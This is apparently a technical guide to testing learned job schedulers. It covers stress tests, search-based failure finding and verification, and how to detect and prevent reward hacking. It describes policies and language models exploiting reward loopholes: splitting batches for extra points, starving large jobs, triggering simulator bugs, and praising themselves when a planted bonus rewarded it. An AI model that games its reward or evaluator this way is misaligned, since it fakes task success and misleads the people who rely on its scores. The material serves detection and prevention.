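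When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight to 0.30, the threshold rule's lead grew from 99 to 487 units. None of the weights they tried changed which controller won any comparison, so the small weight hid only the size of the gap. If every reconfiguration interrupts service, an operator would still want to know about the 27-fold difference in schedule churn, and a separate count of churn would show it whatever the weight.

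### Wrong decisions with the same total

The corrupted input changed DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8% of the situations examined, yet its lead in mean slowdown barely changed. Many waiting jobs may be nearly interchangeable, so that picking the wrong one does little harm. Khilji and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining DeepRM with fewer visible jobs to choose from. With three jobs instead of ten, the corruption did no detectable extra harm, which counts against the explanation. With one job, DeepRM failed to learn the task. The reason its lead barely changed remains unknown.

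The total may also stay steady when the changed decisions leave a large job waiting much longer. *A View on Deep Reinforcement Learning in System Optimization* (2019) notes that DeepRM learns to hold back large jobs to make room for small ones. As the earlier example of the ten-hour job showed, mean slowdown barely changes when one job is starved.

When Khilji and colleagues raised ε to 0.2, one DeepRM run never finished. They reported it separately, outside the range they used for their conclusions. In an acceptance test, a run that never finishes should count as a failure.

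The study covers three systems, two of them from overlapping groups of designers, and all the tests took place in simplified simulators. The figures don't transfer to a factory, where data may be minutes or hours old, but the method does, including the commitment to publish any verdict that reversed during a sweep.

### Searching for failures automatically

A sweep covers only the disturbances that somebody thought of. Search-based testing uses a program to look for failures. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing learned policies, describes the aim as finding states or settings from which the policy fails at its task.

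Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies that play the video game Super Mario Bros. Their method first finds one successful run, called the reference run, without using the learned policy. A program tries one action after another, and when the character dies, the program goes back to the last point with an untried action and continues from there.

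The places where the program had to turn back are valuable because a wrong move there is fatal. Tappler and colleagues define them using three kinds of state:

- An unsafe state is a failure itself, such as the character's death.
- A bad state is one from which every policy is certain to reach an unsafe state.
- A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state.

To test the learned policy, a program replays the reference run up to a boundary state and then gives the policy control for 40 steps. It repeats this ten times and counts the failures. Other tests start slightly before or after the boundary, or run every short combination of actions near it.

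All the policies failed some tests, even after 80,000 training episodes. The policy with the most moves available failed about 38% of the basic tests, and the policy with the fewest moves failed about 10%. Failures were least common early in the level, where the policies had practiced most. The search for the reference run took minutes on a laptop, while training had taken several days on a cluster.

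Chance events slow the search because the program must repeat an action enough times to see its rare outcomes. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one breakdown that has a 0.1% probability per repetition.

### A boundary state in a schedule

A video game makes failure obvious within seconds. A schedule can become impossible to rescue long before anything is late.

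Suppose one machine has two five-hour jobs waiting at hour 0, and a one-hour job arrives every hour. The site has promised to start every job within twelve hours, and the machine can't interrupt a job. One long job must start by hour 7 so that it finishes by hour 12, the deadline for starting the other.

If neither long job has started at hour 7, the shop is in a boundary state. Starting a long job then keeps the promise, but if a short job starts instead, the two long jobs can begin at hours 8 and 13 at the earliest, and no scheduler can then prevent the failure. At hour 8 the longest wait is only eight hours, so a monitor that flags waits over twelve hours would give no alarm for another four hours.

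A search that always tries the short job first would find this state. It would run short jobs until a long job had waited too long, then backtrack to hour 7 because every alternative after that hour also fails. Its reference run would start one long job at hour 7 and the other at hour 12, which is also a boundary state. The tester would replay the run to hour 7 and to hour 12, and record which job the learned policy starts next in each case.

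For this kind of test, the program should try the risky choice first. If it tried the long jobs first instead, it would start them at hours 0 and 5, then run the short jobs in order of arrival. This search would succeed without backtracking, so it would find no boundary states.

The method becomes slow when a mistake and its consequence are far apart. With two choices at each step, a gap of five decisions leaves at most 32 paths to try, but a gap of 50 leaves about 10¹⁵. A simple calculation can shorten the search. At hour 8, adding five hours gives 13, which is past the limit, so the program can backtrack without exploring further.

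The definition of a bad state also needs to be looser for a real shop. If a schedule can recover only when a customer happens to cancel an order, the state isn't formally bad, because failure isn't certain. A tester could instead treat a state as bad when the best available controller fails from it in, say, 95% of simulations.

### Fuzzed runs and changed workloads

Fuzzing means making many altered versions of an input to see whether any causes a failure. Tappler and colleagues altered the reference run by inserting, removing and changing actions, or by joining the start of one run to the end of another. They produced 50 generations of 50 runs, favouring runs that earned high rewards and reached new states when choosing which to copy. They then let the learned policy take over partway through the fuzzed runs. In the early part of the level, only the policy with the fewest moves earned more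 than the fuzzed runs, and only after its longer training.

For a scheduler, this would test how well the policy continues from a queue that another controller left, as it would have to on its first day at a site. Changing the workload is often more useful, since a site has little control over arrivals and breakdowns.

In *Comparing Task Graph Scheduling Algorithms*, Coleman and Krishnamachari (2024) search for workloads on which one scheduler does as badly as possible compared with another. Their program starts with a small random problem and changes one task length, computer speed or dependency at a time. It keeps the change if the first scheduler's makespan grows relative to the second's. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps an unhelpful change, but less often as the search proceeds.

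They applied this to 15 hand-designed scheduling rules. For every rule, the program found a problem on which the rule's makespan was at least twice that of another rule, and for ten of them it was at least five times as long. Many of these rules had looked similar on standard benchmarks.

Such problems may be unrealistic, so Coleman and Krishnamachari repeated some searches using only task lengths, data sizes and computer speeds within the ranges seen in real scientific computing. They still found large gaps between scheduling rules. On one application, they found a problem where a well-known rule called HEFT was about 20% worse than a rule called MaxMin, and another where MaxMin was about 11% worse than HEFT. A tester who searches only for the learned scheduler's failures will therefore make it look worse than the baseline, regardless of which is better, so the tester also has to search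 for the baseline's failures.

*AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to scheduling and placement programs that AI agents had rewritten to raise a benchmark score. Like reinforcement-learning policies, these programs risk fitting the benchmark too closely. The search runs each rewritten program and its human-written original on the same workload and looks for cases where the rewritten one does worse. In 30 rewritten programs it found 49 weaknesses: 25 cases of excessive running time, 11 of excessive memory use, 7 of crashes or invalid results, and 6 of worse solutions. A search that checked only schedule quality would have missed most of them, so a search for scheduler failures should also try to increase decision time.

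### Checking every case in a range

In formal verification, a program analyses the policy's calculations and either proves that a property holds for every input in a range or finds a counterexample. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a small result of this kind for DeepRM. When the queue is full of identical jobs, the policy gives a higher probability to starting the second job than to waiting, however busy the cluster is.

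Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, checked whether users of Decima could get their jobs scheduled sooner by exaggerating the amount of work in them, which wouldn't help under first-come, first-served scheduling. For each of 298 situations with five or ten jobs, they considered all exaggerations up to a factor of twenty. They proved that exaggerating would not help in most situations, but in 20 they found an exaggeration that moved the job to the front.

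A user who learns what to write on the form can cause this failure even when the equipment and data link are working properly. *Jumping the Line* (2026) studies the same problem in language model services, where a user can reword a request so that the scheduler underestimates the length of the answer. Sites where departments estimate their own job times have a similar weakness, and a tester can search for it by letting one simulated department misreport its estimates.

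Wu and colleagues chose situations in which Decima's two highest-ranked jobs had close scores, because those were the most likely to fail. The 20 counterexamples therefore don't mean that lying works 7% of the time in general.

### From a found failure to a failure rate

Finding a failure through search proves that the policy can fail in the simulator under those conditions. Anyone with the same software and seed can reproduce the failure. It doesn't show how often the policy will fail, because the search targeted unusual conditions.

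Kang, You and colleagues (2026) provide clear evidence of this in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They ran five fuzzing methods and random testing on the same policies for twelve hours each. None of the tasks involved scheduling. The table shows, for four of the six methods, the share of test cases that led to a failure.

| Method | Walking robot | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|
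| Random testing | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| MDPFuzz | 3.3% | 15.2% |
| QDFuzz | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1.3% | 3.8% |

Each column tests the same policy, so the differences come from the search method. Only random testing estimates how often the policy fails, and that estimate, like a bound from the rule of three, applies only to the simulated conditions.

The number of failures found is also a poor measure of how many faults there are. MDPFuzz found almost 12,000 failures of the walking robot, but when Kang and colleagues grouped the runs by behaviour, they got only about 13 groups. The starting conditions that led to failures had almost no overlap between methods, so one search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Random testing found more failures than four of the five fuzzers on the two simpler tasks, which makes it a sensible first step.

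A failure found by search shows a fault in the scheduler only if it was avoidable, since no scheduler can keep up with more work than the machines can do. Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded in the same conditions. Someone testing a scheduler can use the baseline controller or a solver for the same check. The check can discard real faults, because the second controller may share the scheduler's weakness.

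Testers can then use the site's records to estimate roughly how often the failing conditions occur. Suppose a search finds that the policy breaks the twelve-hour promise whenever machines 1 and 2 both break down in a shift with a rush order. If each machine breaks down in 2% of shifts, rush orders arrive in 5%, and these events are independent, they coincide once in 50,000 shifts, or about once in 46 years at three shifts a day. But if a power dip stops both machines in 0.5% of shifts, the combination occurs about once in 4,000 shifts, or once in less than four years. Either figure covers only the combination that the search found, and the policy may fail in others.

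Training the policy on the failures can make it more robust, but it can also make it fail more often. When Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot's policy on failures from one fuzzer, random testing found 48% more failures than before. Retraining on failures from another fuzzer made the policy more robust against all six methods. The tester should therefore keep some of the failures out of the retraining and repeat the random tests afterwards.

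## Finding reward hacking in the test results

Stability and stress tests can miss reward hacking, so the tester also compares the scheduler's reward with what happened to the jobs. Many of these checks reuse saved runs. Each check misses some kinds of hacking, so a test plan needs several.

### Return and tardiness over four checkpoints

Suppose a factory scheduler earns one point for every batch it finishes. The tester saves four checkpoints during training and runs each on the same simulated weeks. The table shows weekly averages.

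| Checkpoint | Return | Total tardiness, hours | Change in return | Change in tardiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | | |
| 2 | 120 | 42 | +20 | −8 |
| 3 | 140 | 44 | +20 | +2 |
| 4 | 160 | 60 | +20 | +16 |

Reward rises and lateness falls up to checkpoint 2. After that, both rise. The 2-hour increase in lateness at checkpoint 3 could be chance, and if the paired weeks give an interval of ±3 hours, only the 16-hour jump is clear evidence of harm. But a 20-point gain in reward with no reduction in lateness is already a reason to look at the schedules.

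The return and tardiness columns have to come from the same runs. Training logs usually record the return on other weeks, while the policy is still choosing partly at random, so pairing that return with tardiness from the test runs could make an overfitted policy look like one that is reward hacking. If the return falls while tardiness rises, the cause is more likely to be the degradation during training described earlier than reward hacking.

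The overall correlation between return and tardiness is an unreliable way to detect reward hacking. If the reward works, a higher return goes with lower tardiness, so the correlation should be negative. After checkpoint 3 it is −0.72, even though tardiness has stopped improving. After checkpoint 4 it is +0.51, but with only four data points, a correlation at least that strong would occur about half the time even if return and tardiness were unrelated.

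More data can make this alarm worse. Suppose the tester had also saved four earlier checkpoints, with returns of 20, 40, 60 and 80 and tardiness of 90, 80, 70 and 60 hours. The correlation over all eight checkpoints is −0.83, because the long period of real improvement outweighs the end of the run.

It is better to compare each checkpoint with the ones just before it. *EvalStop*, a scheme for computing platforms that train language models, stops a training job after k consecutive declines in an independent evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. With k = 2, this rule would stop training in the example at checkpoint 4 and keep checkpoint 2.

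Such a rule needs a minimum size for a rise in tardiness. If true tardiness is constant and each result has an independent random error, any three successive results have a one-in-six chance of being in increasing order. Twenty checkpoints would therefore produce three false alarms on average. To avoid them, the tester can ignore rises smaller than the paired interval.

A plot over checkpoints doesn't reveal exploits that the policy used from the start. The tester can catch some of them by scoring the site's present controller with the learned scheduler's reward function. If the present controller scores 118 points with 40 hours of tardiness, it scores lower than checkpoint 4 but produces a better schedule, so the reward function ranks the two in the wrong order.

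An early checkpoint that shows no reward hacking is weak evidence that later ones won't hack. *SimHack* (2026), a reinforcement-learning study, found that the initial hacking rate doesn't determine when hacking begins. A policy that rarely hacks at first may discover an exploit during training and quickly come to rely on it.

### Reading individual schedules

The plot shows when the problem began but not why. To find the cause, the tester picks the weeks in which tardiness rose most between checkpoints 2 and 4, lists the jobs that became later, and traces the worst of them back to the first decision where the two schedules differ.

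In this example, each week contains 120 operations, but the schedules from checkpoint 4 contain 160 batches because the policy has split 40 operations in two. Each half earns a point, so the return rises by 40 with no extra work. Every batch needs half an hour of set-up, so the splits add 20 machine-hours of set-up a week, and jobs wait longer.

Calculating the maximum possible score before training would have alerted the tester earlier. A week with 120 operations can't earn more than 120 points unless something counts twice, so the 140 points at checkpoint 3 were already suspicious. The tester can calculate such a maximum for many rewards.

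Testing on new simulated weeks would not have exposed the cause, because splitting earns points in those weeks too. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports a similar result for programming agents. Adding held-out test cases barely improved detection, but a language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective in unambiguous cases.

A tester who only reads the schedules will miss any reward hacking that doesn't look wrong to them. Splitting jobs is normal in factories because the next machine can start early on the first half, so a reader might reasonably take the 40 splits for good planning. The tester needs an experiment to determine whether they are good planning or reward hacking.

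### Closing the loophole and running again

The quick version of the experiment blocks the suspected exploit without retraining the policy. Whenever checkpoint 4 schedules half an operation, the simulator runs the whole operation. If tardiness falls from 60 hours to about 45, the splits caused most of the harm. If it rises, the splits were helping, and the tester has to look for another cause.

The slower version retrains the scheduler with the loophole closed, for example by giving one point per operation regardless of how many batches it takes. This shows what training produces when the exploit no longer earns extra reward. The tester again needs to use several seeds.

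*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) measures reward hacking in language models by the share of training seeds that end in hacking and by the trained model's performance with the loophole disabled. It also counts a run as hacking if the share of correct answers falls below half of the original model's. Scheduler tests should likewise record runs in which performance collapses, since a policy that stops splitting batches is no improvement if it also stops doing useful work.

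A rerun tests only the loophole that somebody suspected, and the first attempt to close it may fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) trained an agent to create dangerous situations for a mobile robot, but the agent collected reward by repeatedly creating medium-risk ones. The researchers first tried ending a run when the agent stayed close to the robot for too long without a collision. When they tested again, they found that this had reduced the behaviour but not stopped it. They then rewarded only the riskiest moment of each run instead of the sum over all moments, and found no more hacking in the test runs.

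### Sudden drops as agents become more capable

In the example, return rises smoothly and tardiness worsens over two checkpoints. Real declines can be more abrupt. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the true objective. Five of the nine rewards led to hacking.

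In one traffic task, cars joined a highway from a ramp. The true objective included a short average commute, but the flawed reward was average speed. Agents with small neural networks let their car merge, which slowed the highway slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then drove faster, so average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

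In four of the nine settings, performance on the true objective dropped sharply at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. They also varied other aspects of the agents' ability. In the Atari game, longer training raised the reward, but the true score improved at first and then fell. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the reward about the same but worsened performance on the true objective.

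Pan and colleagues saw the sudden drops when comparing separately trained networks of different sizes, so a checkpoint plot for a small network might give no warning about a larger one. If a scheduler's designers enlarge its network, train it for longer or give it more actions, the tester has to repeat the search for hacking.

Pan and colleagues also show that a strong correlation between the reward and the true objective does little to protect against reward hacking. Over 30 runs of each trained agent, the correlation was clearly positive in most cases, even where hacking occurred. None of their tasks involved scheduling, and they designed the reward flaws themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

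Later work has confirmed the traffic result and tried to explain it. In *Correlated Proxies*, average speed was a good proxy for commute time when cars drove as people do. People hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, but training on speed led the policy into situations like this, where speed no longer tracked commute time. The policy's true score was about 25 times worse than a human driving model's. Much of the recent research on detection concerns language models, where researchers can plant loopholes and observe when a model starts exploiting them during training.

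### Re-scoring the same runs

Pan and colleagues divide their flawed rewards into three groups. A misweighted reward includes the right quantities in the wrong proportions. An ontological error uses the wrong quantity, such as speed instead of commute time. An error of scope measures the right quantity in too small an area, such as by counting traffic on highways but not on local streets.

Misweighting is the easiest to check for because the tester doesn't need to run new simulations. The tester saves each part of the reward separately, such as hours late and number of tool changes, then recalculates the totals with other weights. Suppose the weekly results are as follows.

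| Controller | Hours late | Tool changes | Cost at 0.1 per change | Cost at 0.3 per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scheduler | 30 | 200 | 50 | 90 |
| Present controller | 60 | 40 | 64 | 72 |

The two schedulers are equally good when 30 + 200w = 60 + 40w, which gives w ≈ 0.19. The learned scheduler is better only if a tool change does less harm than about 11 minutes of lateness. Operators may find it hard to say exactly how much harm a tool change does, but they can often say whether it is worse than 11 minutes of lateness.

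Re-scoring with other weights evaluates only the existing policy, and training with those weights could produce a different one. Re-scoring also can't reveal harm that nobody recorded. If the learned scheduler saves time by sending difficult jobs to a neighbouring department, changing the weights for lateness and tool changes won't expose it. The tester has to measure everything the scheduler's decisions affect, including work that leaves its area.

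### Longer runs and missing jobs

To find starved jobs, the tester doubles the length of the run and compares the longest waits in the two runs. In the earlier example with one ten-hour job and a stream of one-hour jobs, extending the stream from 20 to 40 hours raises the ten-hour job's wait from 20 to 40 hours. A longest wait that grows by an hour for every hour added to the run is strong evidence that the policy is leaving some job until last.

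The tester also counts the jobs left unfinished at the end of the test and records their ages. In another version of the test, new jobs stop arriving and the scheduler has to clear the queue, so the neglected jobs finish and their waiting times count toward the averages.

Longer runs also expose a policy that exploits the end of the episode. If training always stops after 100 hours, the scheduler may never be penalized for a job that would finish late at hour 110, so it can get more reward by postponing that job. But a policy may also do badly after hour 100 because its training didn't include such long queues or late times. To tell the two apart, the tester can check whether decisions shortly before hour 100 change when the run is set to end at hour 80 or 120. This works only if the scheduler's input includes the time remaining; otherwise, the tester has to train with different episode lengths.

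Lengthening the run does little to expose an exploit that works in the same way every hour, such as splitting batches.

A separate check is for jobs that disappear. At every moment in the run,

jobs at the start + arrivals = jobs finished + jobs still present.

Suppose the shop starts empty, 500 jobs arrive, 470 finish and 18 are still present, so 12 are missing. The simulator may have dropped them because a queue was full, or deleted them after a breakdown. If the site allows cancellations, the equation needs a separate term for them.

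The list of arrivals should come from the workload file, which the scheduler can't affect. The tester then matches job IDs as well as totals, because one lost job and one duplicated job would leave the total unchanged.

A simulator bug can make jobs go missing, and this can lead to reward hacking if the policy learns to trigger the bug. To check for this, the tester can run the current controller on the same weeks. If one job goes missing under the current controller and twelve under the learned scheduler, training has probably favoured decisions that fill the queue and make jobs disappear. This check doesn't detect starved jobs, because they are still present in the simulation.

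### Running the policy in a second simulator

In the Atari game, some of Pan and colleagues' agents found a bug that held their plane still at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running. This earned them a high reward for surviving without shooting. A scheduler could similarly exploit a bug in its simulator. The return and the operational measures might then both look good, because both come from the same faulty simulation.

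A second simulator can expose this if someone else writes it, as with the independent schedule checker. The tester first replays one recorded schedule in both simulators, with the same arrivals, processing times and breakdowns. Any difference must then come from the simulators, and the first event where they differ usually leads to the cause. The tester then runs both the policy and the present controller in each simulator. Suppose total tardiness comes out like this:

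| Controller | First simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Present controller | 40 hours | 41 hours |
| Learned scheduler | 30 hours | 45 hours |

The present controller gets nearly the same result in both simulators, so the second is not simply harder. The learned scheduler goes from 10 hours better than the controller in the first to 4 hours worse in the second, which suggests that it depends on something particular to the first simulator.

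The drop in performance might also come from an unstable policy that reacts badly to small differences in timing. If so, adding small timing errors to the first simulator should cause a similar drop. If it doesn't, exploitation is the more likely explanation.

The method misses errors that the simulators share. If both programmers use the same incorrect table of processing times, the results will agree. A flaw in the reward may also carry over. Splitting batches would earn just as many points in a second simulator, although that simulator's tardiness figures would show the harm.

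### Automatic detectors

Reading schedules takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the search for reward hacking. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built six detectors and applied them to 15,247 training episodes. On 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking (the recall), and 78.4% of their alarms were correct (the precision).

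One detector looks for a weakening link between the reward and the true objective. It calculates their correlation ρ over windows of 50 time steps and raises an alarm if

ρ_expected − ρ_current > 0.5,

where the expected value comes from the early part of training. If the correlation was 0.8 early in training and is now 0.2, the difference is 0.6 and the detector flags the episode. Using short windows avoids some of the trouble with the overall correlation in the four-checkpoint example. But the detector assumes that early training was free of hacking, and it needs a measurement of the true objective at every step.

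Another detector looks only at actions. From normal episodes, it learns how likely each action is after the previous two. It then calculates the perplexity of a new episode with N actions,

PPL = 2^(−(1/N) Σ log₂ P(aᵢ | aᵢ₋₂, aᵢ₋₁)),

and flags the episode if the result is more than two standard deviations above the normal average. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict. If every action had a probability of one in eight, it would be 8.

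This detector could miss a starved job. Suppose normal schedules pick the short job 80% of the time, whatever came before, which gives them a perplexity of about 1.65. A policy that always picks the short job has a perplexity of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Because this policy is more predictable than normal, a detector that flags only high values would miss it. A tester who uses this method should also set a lower limit.

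The evidence for schedulers is indirect because none of the fifteen environments involves scheduling. They are five Atari games, four simulated robots, three grid mazes and three purpose-built tasks. The figure of 15,247 episodes also overstates the evidence for the detectors' accuracy, because the detectors themselves labelled 13,091 of them. An episode counted as hacking if at least three of the six detectors agreed. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this labelling is circular and calculate precision and recall only from the experts' labels.

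Precision also depends on how common hacking is. In the labelled set, about 459 episodes (21.3%) involved hacking. The reported percentages imply about 375 correct alarms and 103 false ones, so the detectors wrongly flagged about 6% of clean episodes. If only 2% of a site's test runs involved hacking, 1,000 runs would produce about 16 correct alarms and 60 false ones. About four out of five alarms would be wrong, though they would still be useful for choosing which schedules to read.

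### Stress tests for the scoring

Shihab and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026 and retitled it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The revision adds language model training to the original's coverage of reinforcement learning. It treats hacking in both fields as exploiting weaknesses in an evaluator, meaning whatever assigns the score, and introduces a method called the Evaluator Stress Test.

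To test the evaluator, the tester alters a finished schedule in a way that shouldn't change its return, for example by renumbering the jobs, swapping two identical machines, or recording one operation as two halves with no gap between them. In the four-checkpoint example, splitting an operation this way would earn an extra point, which would expose the loophole before any training.

The tester also makes changes that should affect the return. If delaying a large job by a week hardly lowers the return, the reward gives the scheduler little reason to start that job. Both kinds of test can find loopholes that no policy has used yet. They don't show whether a policy would learn to use those loopholes during training, and they miss any flaw unrelated to the changes the tester made.

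### Planting a loophole

If all these checks find nothing, the policy may not be reward hacking, or the checks may be missing it. The tester can measure how much the checks miss by planting loopholes in the simulation and seeing whether they catch policies that exploit them.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied reward hacking in a language model that learned from another model's scores. They added half a point whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as praising itself. They recorded this bonus separately from the ordinary score so they could see when the two diverged. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which both the bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds.

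Six of the eight planted loopholes were exploited during training. Two automatic monitors that examined each step in isolation each missed three of the six, and giving one of them the scores as well didn't help. An AI agent that compared early and late stages of training found all six, and the better of its two versions estimated when the exploitation began to within 20 steps on average. This supports comparing checkpoints rather than inspecting only the final policy.

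For a scheduler, one team could add 0.2 points for every waiting job that the policy moves to another queue. It trains some policies with this bonus and some without, and gives them all to a second team, which runs its usual checks without seeing the reward. The first team then works through the results in order:

1. It checks which policies exploited the bonus, by comparing how often they move jobs with how often the clean policies do.
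2. It leaves out policies that were offered the bonus but didn't use it, since there was no hacking to find.
3. It divides the number of hacking policies that the second team missed by the total number of hacking policies.
4. It counts how many clean policies the second team wrongly accused.

A small experiment gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If the second team misses three of ten loopholes, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even if it misses none, the rate could be as high as 26%. The experiment also needs several kinds of loophole, because checks that catch needless moves may not catch a starved job.

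Wang and colleagues also found that hacking began sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good answers, with the start ranging from step 68 to step 478. A short training run may therefore end before the scheduler exploits a planted bonus for something it rarely does. Real loopholes may also be subtler than the planted ones, so the measured miss rate is probably too low.

A second evaluator, like a second simulator, helps only if it doesn't share the first one's flaw. In Wang and colleagues' results, a model that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the planted bonus. But on a general test judged by another language model, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge may have given higher scores for the same habits that the bonus rewarded.

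### When the true objective is unmeasured

Some of what operators want from a schedule is never recorded in the data. For example, they may want to keep skilled staff or loyal customers, and a bad schedule might take several months to drive them away. In Shihab and colleagues' work, the two most useful detectors compared the reward with the true objective. Removing either one lowered the combined accuracy score from 0.80 to about 0.76, while removing any other detector lowered it by at most about 0.01.

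A tester who can't measure the true objective can still detect impossible returns, missing jobs and rewards that change with irrelevant details. Comparing the scheduler with a trusted policy can also reveal unusual behaviour. Pan and colleagues tried this by comparing the probabilities that a trusted policy and an unknown one gave to each action in the same situation.

One of their measures is the Hellinger distance, which for a choice between several jobs is ½ Σ (√p − √q)², where p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give each job. It is 0 if the policies give the same probabilities and 1 if they never choose the same job. If the trusted policy chooses between two jobs with probabilities of 55% and 45%, and the unknown one with 90% and 10%, the distance is 0.08.

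The table shows results for two detectors. Each figure is the chance that the detector scores a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Average Jensen–Shannon distance | Range of Hellinger distances |
|---|---|---|
| Highway merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merging, too small an area | 74.6% | 57.1% |
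| Highway merging, speed instead of commute | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic policy, political cost left out | 45.2% | 88.1% |

Neither detector works on every task, and someone who didn't know the flaw couldn't tell which to use. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so the percentages are rough.

Comparing actions can also miss small differences that have large effects. In the insulin task in *Correlated Proxies*, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time than the trusted policy left the patient's glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A scheduler could likewise agree with the current controller on 99 decisions in 100 and still postpone the same large job every time. Comparing the ages of waiting jobs under the two policies would expose this.

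The same work derives a limit on the possible harm. Let r be the correlation between the reward and the true objective over the trusted policy's decisions, and let χ² measure how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the trusted policy's. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (reward gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

with both gains in standard deviations under the trusted policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the reward gain is 0.9. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.4. If χ² is 4, the limit is about −0.4, so the new policy might be worse than the trusted one.

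This avoids measuring the true objective for the new policy, but somebody still has to measure it for the trusted policy to find r. Operators could do so by rating a sample of the present controller's decisions. The formula gives no limit if the new policy reaches situations that the trusted one never does. For example, if the present controller never leaves a job waiting for ten days and the learned scheduler does, χ² is infinite.

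A scheduler also leaves less evidence than a language model, which often writes out its reasoning. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small detector on records of AI agents doing computer tasks. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs, it caught 83% of the hacking when the records included the agents' reasoning. A version trained only on commands and their results caught 23%. Large language models caught 44% on similar records without the reasoning. Actions therefore carry some evidence of hacking, but much less than actions and reasoning together.

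The remaining option is to ask experienced planners, who know what the site wants. The tester prints pairs of schedules for the same week, one from the learned scheduler and one from the present controller, hides which is which, and asks the planners which they would rather run. If they prefer the controller's schedule in 28 of 40 pairs, the result is unlikely to be chance, because a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time if they were choosing at random. Their reasons matter as much as the count, because the planners may point out a problem that nobody had thought to measure. However, they can judge only what is visible in a schedule, so they may not notice that it will wear out a machine or drive away a customer by the end of the year.

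## Changing the reward, actions and constraints to prevent reward hacking

When the tester finds an exploit, the designers have to ensure that the agent no longer gains from it. They can change the reward, set limits that no reward can outweigh, remove some of the agent's actions, or keep the policy close to one that the site's operators already trust. Each repair has a drawback and leaves some kinds of hacking possible.

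### Rewarding only the final result

The simplest fix is to replace the intermediate rewards with a single reward at the end, based on what the operators want. Lassoued and colleagues did this in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*. They report that a final makespan penalty consistently worked better than more frequent rewards, such as one for machine utilisation at each step, and attribute this to reward hacking.

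The drawback of a final reward is that the agent learns more slowly or not at all. Hoss, Link and Klarmann (2026), in *Scalable Production Scheduling*, found that a final reward was enough for small job shops, but training became unreliable from 20 jobs and 20 machines upwards. *SOAR* (2026), a study of warehouse robots, also notes that the makespan depends only on the robot that finishes last, so the other robots can improve without any change in the reward.

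*SOAR* therefore replaces the longest working time with a smoother quantity. It raises each robot's working time to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. This gives every robot some influence on the reward, but the reward is again a proxy. If one plan gives two robots 10 and 2 hours of work and another gives them 9 hours each, the second plan finishes an hour earlier. With p = 4, the plans score 8.4 and 9.0, and since lower is better, training would favour the slower plan. With p = 10, they score 9.3 and 9.0, which ranks them correctly.

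Some rewards, such as the change-in-makespan and lower-bound rewards described earlier, give feedback at every step and still add up to the final goal. Designers can use such a reward when the goal is makespan alone. If lateness also matters, they have to add it to the goal and choose a weight for it, and that weight can be wrong.

### Potential-based shaping

Suppose the designers add a bonus of 1 point for each job start to encourage the agent to keep machines busy. If the simulator allows pauses, the agent can pause and restart the same job ten times and earn 10 points without getting any extra work done.

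This has happened outside scheduling. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add frequent rewards without creating such loops. The designers give every state s a number φ(s), called its potential. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

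F = γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In the pause-and-restart example, let γ be 1 and let the potential be the number of running jobs. Starting a job raises the potential by 1 and earns 1 point, while pausing it loses 1 point, so ten pauses and restarts earn nothing in total. Finishing a job also loses 1 point, because one fewer job is then running.

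The same cancellation happens in any run. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards are

(γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) + (γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁)) + (γ³φ(s₃) − γ²φ(s₂)) = γ³φ(s₃) − φ(s₀).

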